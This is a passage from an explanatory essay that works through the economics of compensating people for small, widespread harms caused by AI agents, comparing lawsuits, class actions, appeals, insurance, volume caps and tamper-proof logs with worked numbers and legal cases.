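The bottom rows are more realistic for small harms. If a claim takes three hours and the victim values an hour at $40, claiming costs $120 to recover $100. Most of 1,000 people who each lost $100 will therefore give up, whereas a single victim who lost $100,000 would hire a lawyer. Better Markets describes a lawsuit in which families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of relying on patients to give up when it used an AI model to deny care to the elderly. These are allegations, though a court has let the case proceed.

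A court could make up for missing claims by awarding claimants more than they lost. Suppose one action in 1,000 causes $100 of harm, and only 10% of victims claim. Damages of $1,000 per claim would bring the operator's expected cost to 10 cents an action, the same as if every victim had claimed $100. But nobody knows what share of victims claim, and a small company may go bankrupt before it has paid every claimant.

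Liability can be useful even when it doesn't stop the action. Suppose an action earns the operator 5 cents and causes an expected 10 cents of harm, and a 2-cent check would prevent 90% of that harm. If victims recover their losses in a share e of cases, the operator's expected profit is 5 − 10e cents without the check and 3 − e cents with it, so the check pays for itself once e exceeds about 22%. The action would then go ahead with an expected harm of 1 cent, leaving everyone together 2 cents better off than if it had stopped.

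It's unclear how strictly the law will hold companies liable. Better Markets expects courts to move close to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues consider this an open question and warn that such liability could discourage companies from using agents if there is no way to manage or insure the risk. It would be good to discourage the five-cent action without the check. Blycha and colleagues also note that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards after several cyberattacks involving its agents. That case may help determine how much care is enough.

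### What each remedy costs per person

The cost of a remedy matters as much as whether the law offers it. The table compares the cost of several remedies for the 1,000 people harmed by the million actions. The hours are invented, and everyone's time is valued at $40 an hour.

| Remedy | Human time | Cost per person harmed | What that person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lawsuits | 5 hours each | $200 | compensation |
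| Class action | 2,000 hours, plus 15 minutes each | $90 | compensation |
| Appeal | 1.5 hours each | $60 | explanation and correction |
| Insurance claim | 30 minutes each | $20 | compensation |
| Search of the logs | 15 minutes each | $10 | a record of what happened |
| Cap on volume | 8 hours in total | $0.32 | nothing |

Separate lawsuits cost twice as much as the harm they repair. A class action costs less because its members share most of the work. With 10,000 victims, the cost would fall to $18 per person. Both kinds of lawsuit can also penalize the operator if it has to pay enough.

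Insurance ensures that victims can be paid. If a faulty update harms all 1,000 people on the same day, an operator with only $20,000 can pay a fifth of what it owes, while an insurer could pay all of it. But insurance doesn't solve the problem of victims not claiming. If every victim claimed, a fair premium would be at least 10 cents an action, and the operator would stop because the action would no longer be profitable. If only 10% claimed, the premium could be as low as 1 cent, and the action would stay profitable.

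A cap on volume is the least work because setting it takes the same time however many cases there are. If it stops the agent after 100,000 actions, only about 100 people are harmed before someone has to decide whether to continue. Trading limits could have contained Knight Capital's losses in a similar way. But a cap also blocks useful actions, and it doesn't protect those first 100 people.

Logs that the operator can't alter can make the other remedies much cheaper. Suppose 1% of 1,000 victims appeal. The ten appeals cost $600, and one reveals that a faulty rule caused all the harm. If staff then spend 40 hours, or $1,600, using the logs to find everyone the rule affected, the operator can compensate all 1,000 for an administrative cost of $2.20 each. Compensating everyone raises the share of harms paid for from 1% to 100%, so the five-cent action stops being profitable.

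This works only if the harms have a common cause and the operator has to look for the other victims. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging had found such a cause. The department had a record of everyone whose debt depended on averaging, but it corrected only the debts of people who appealed.
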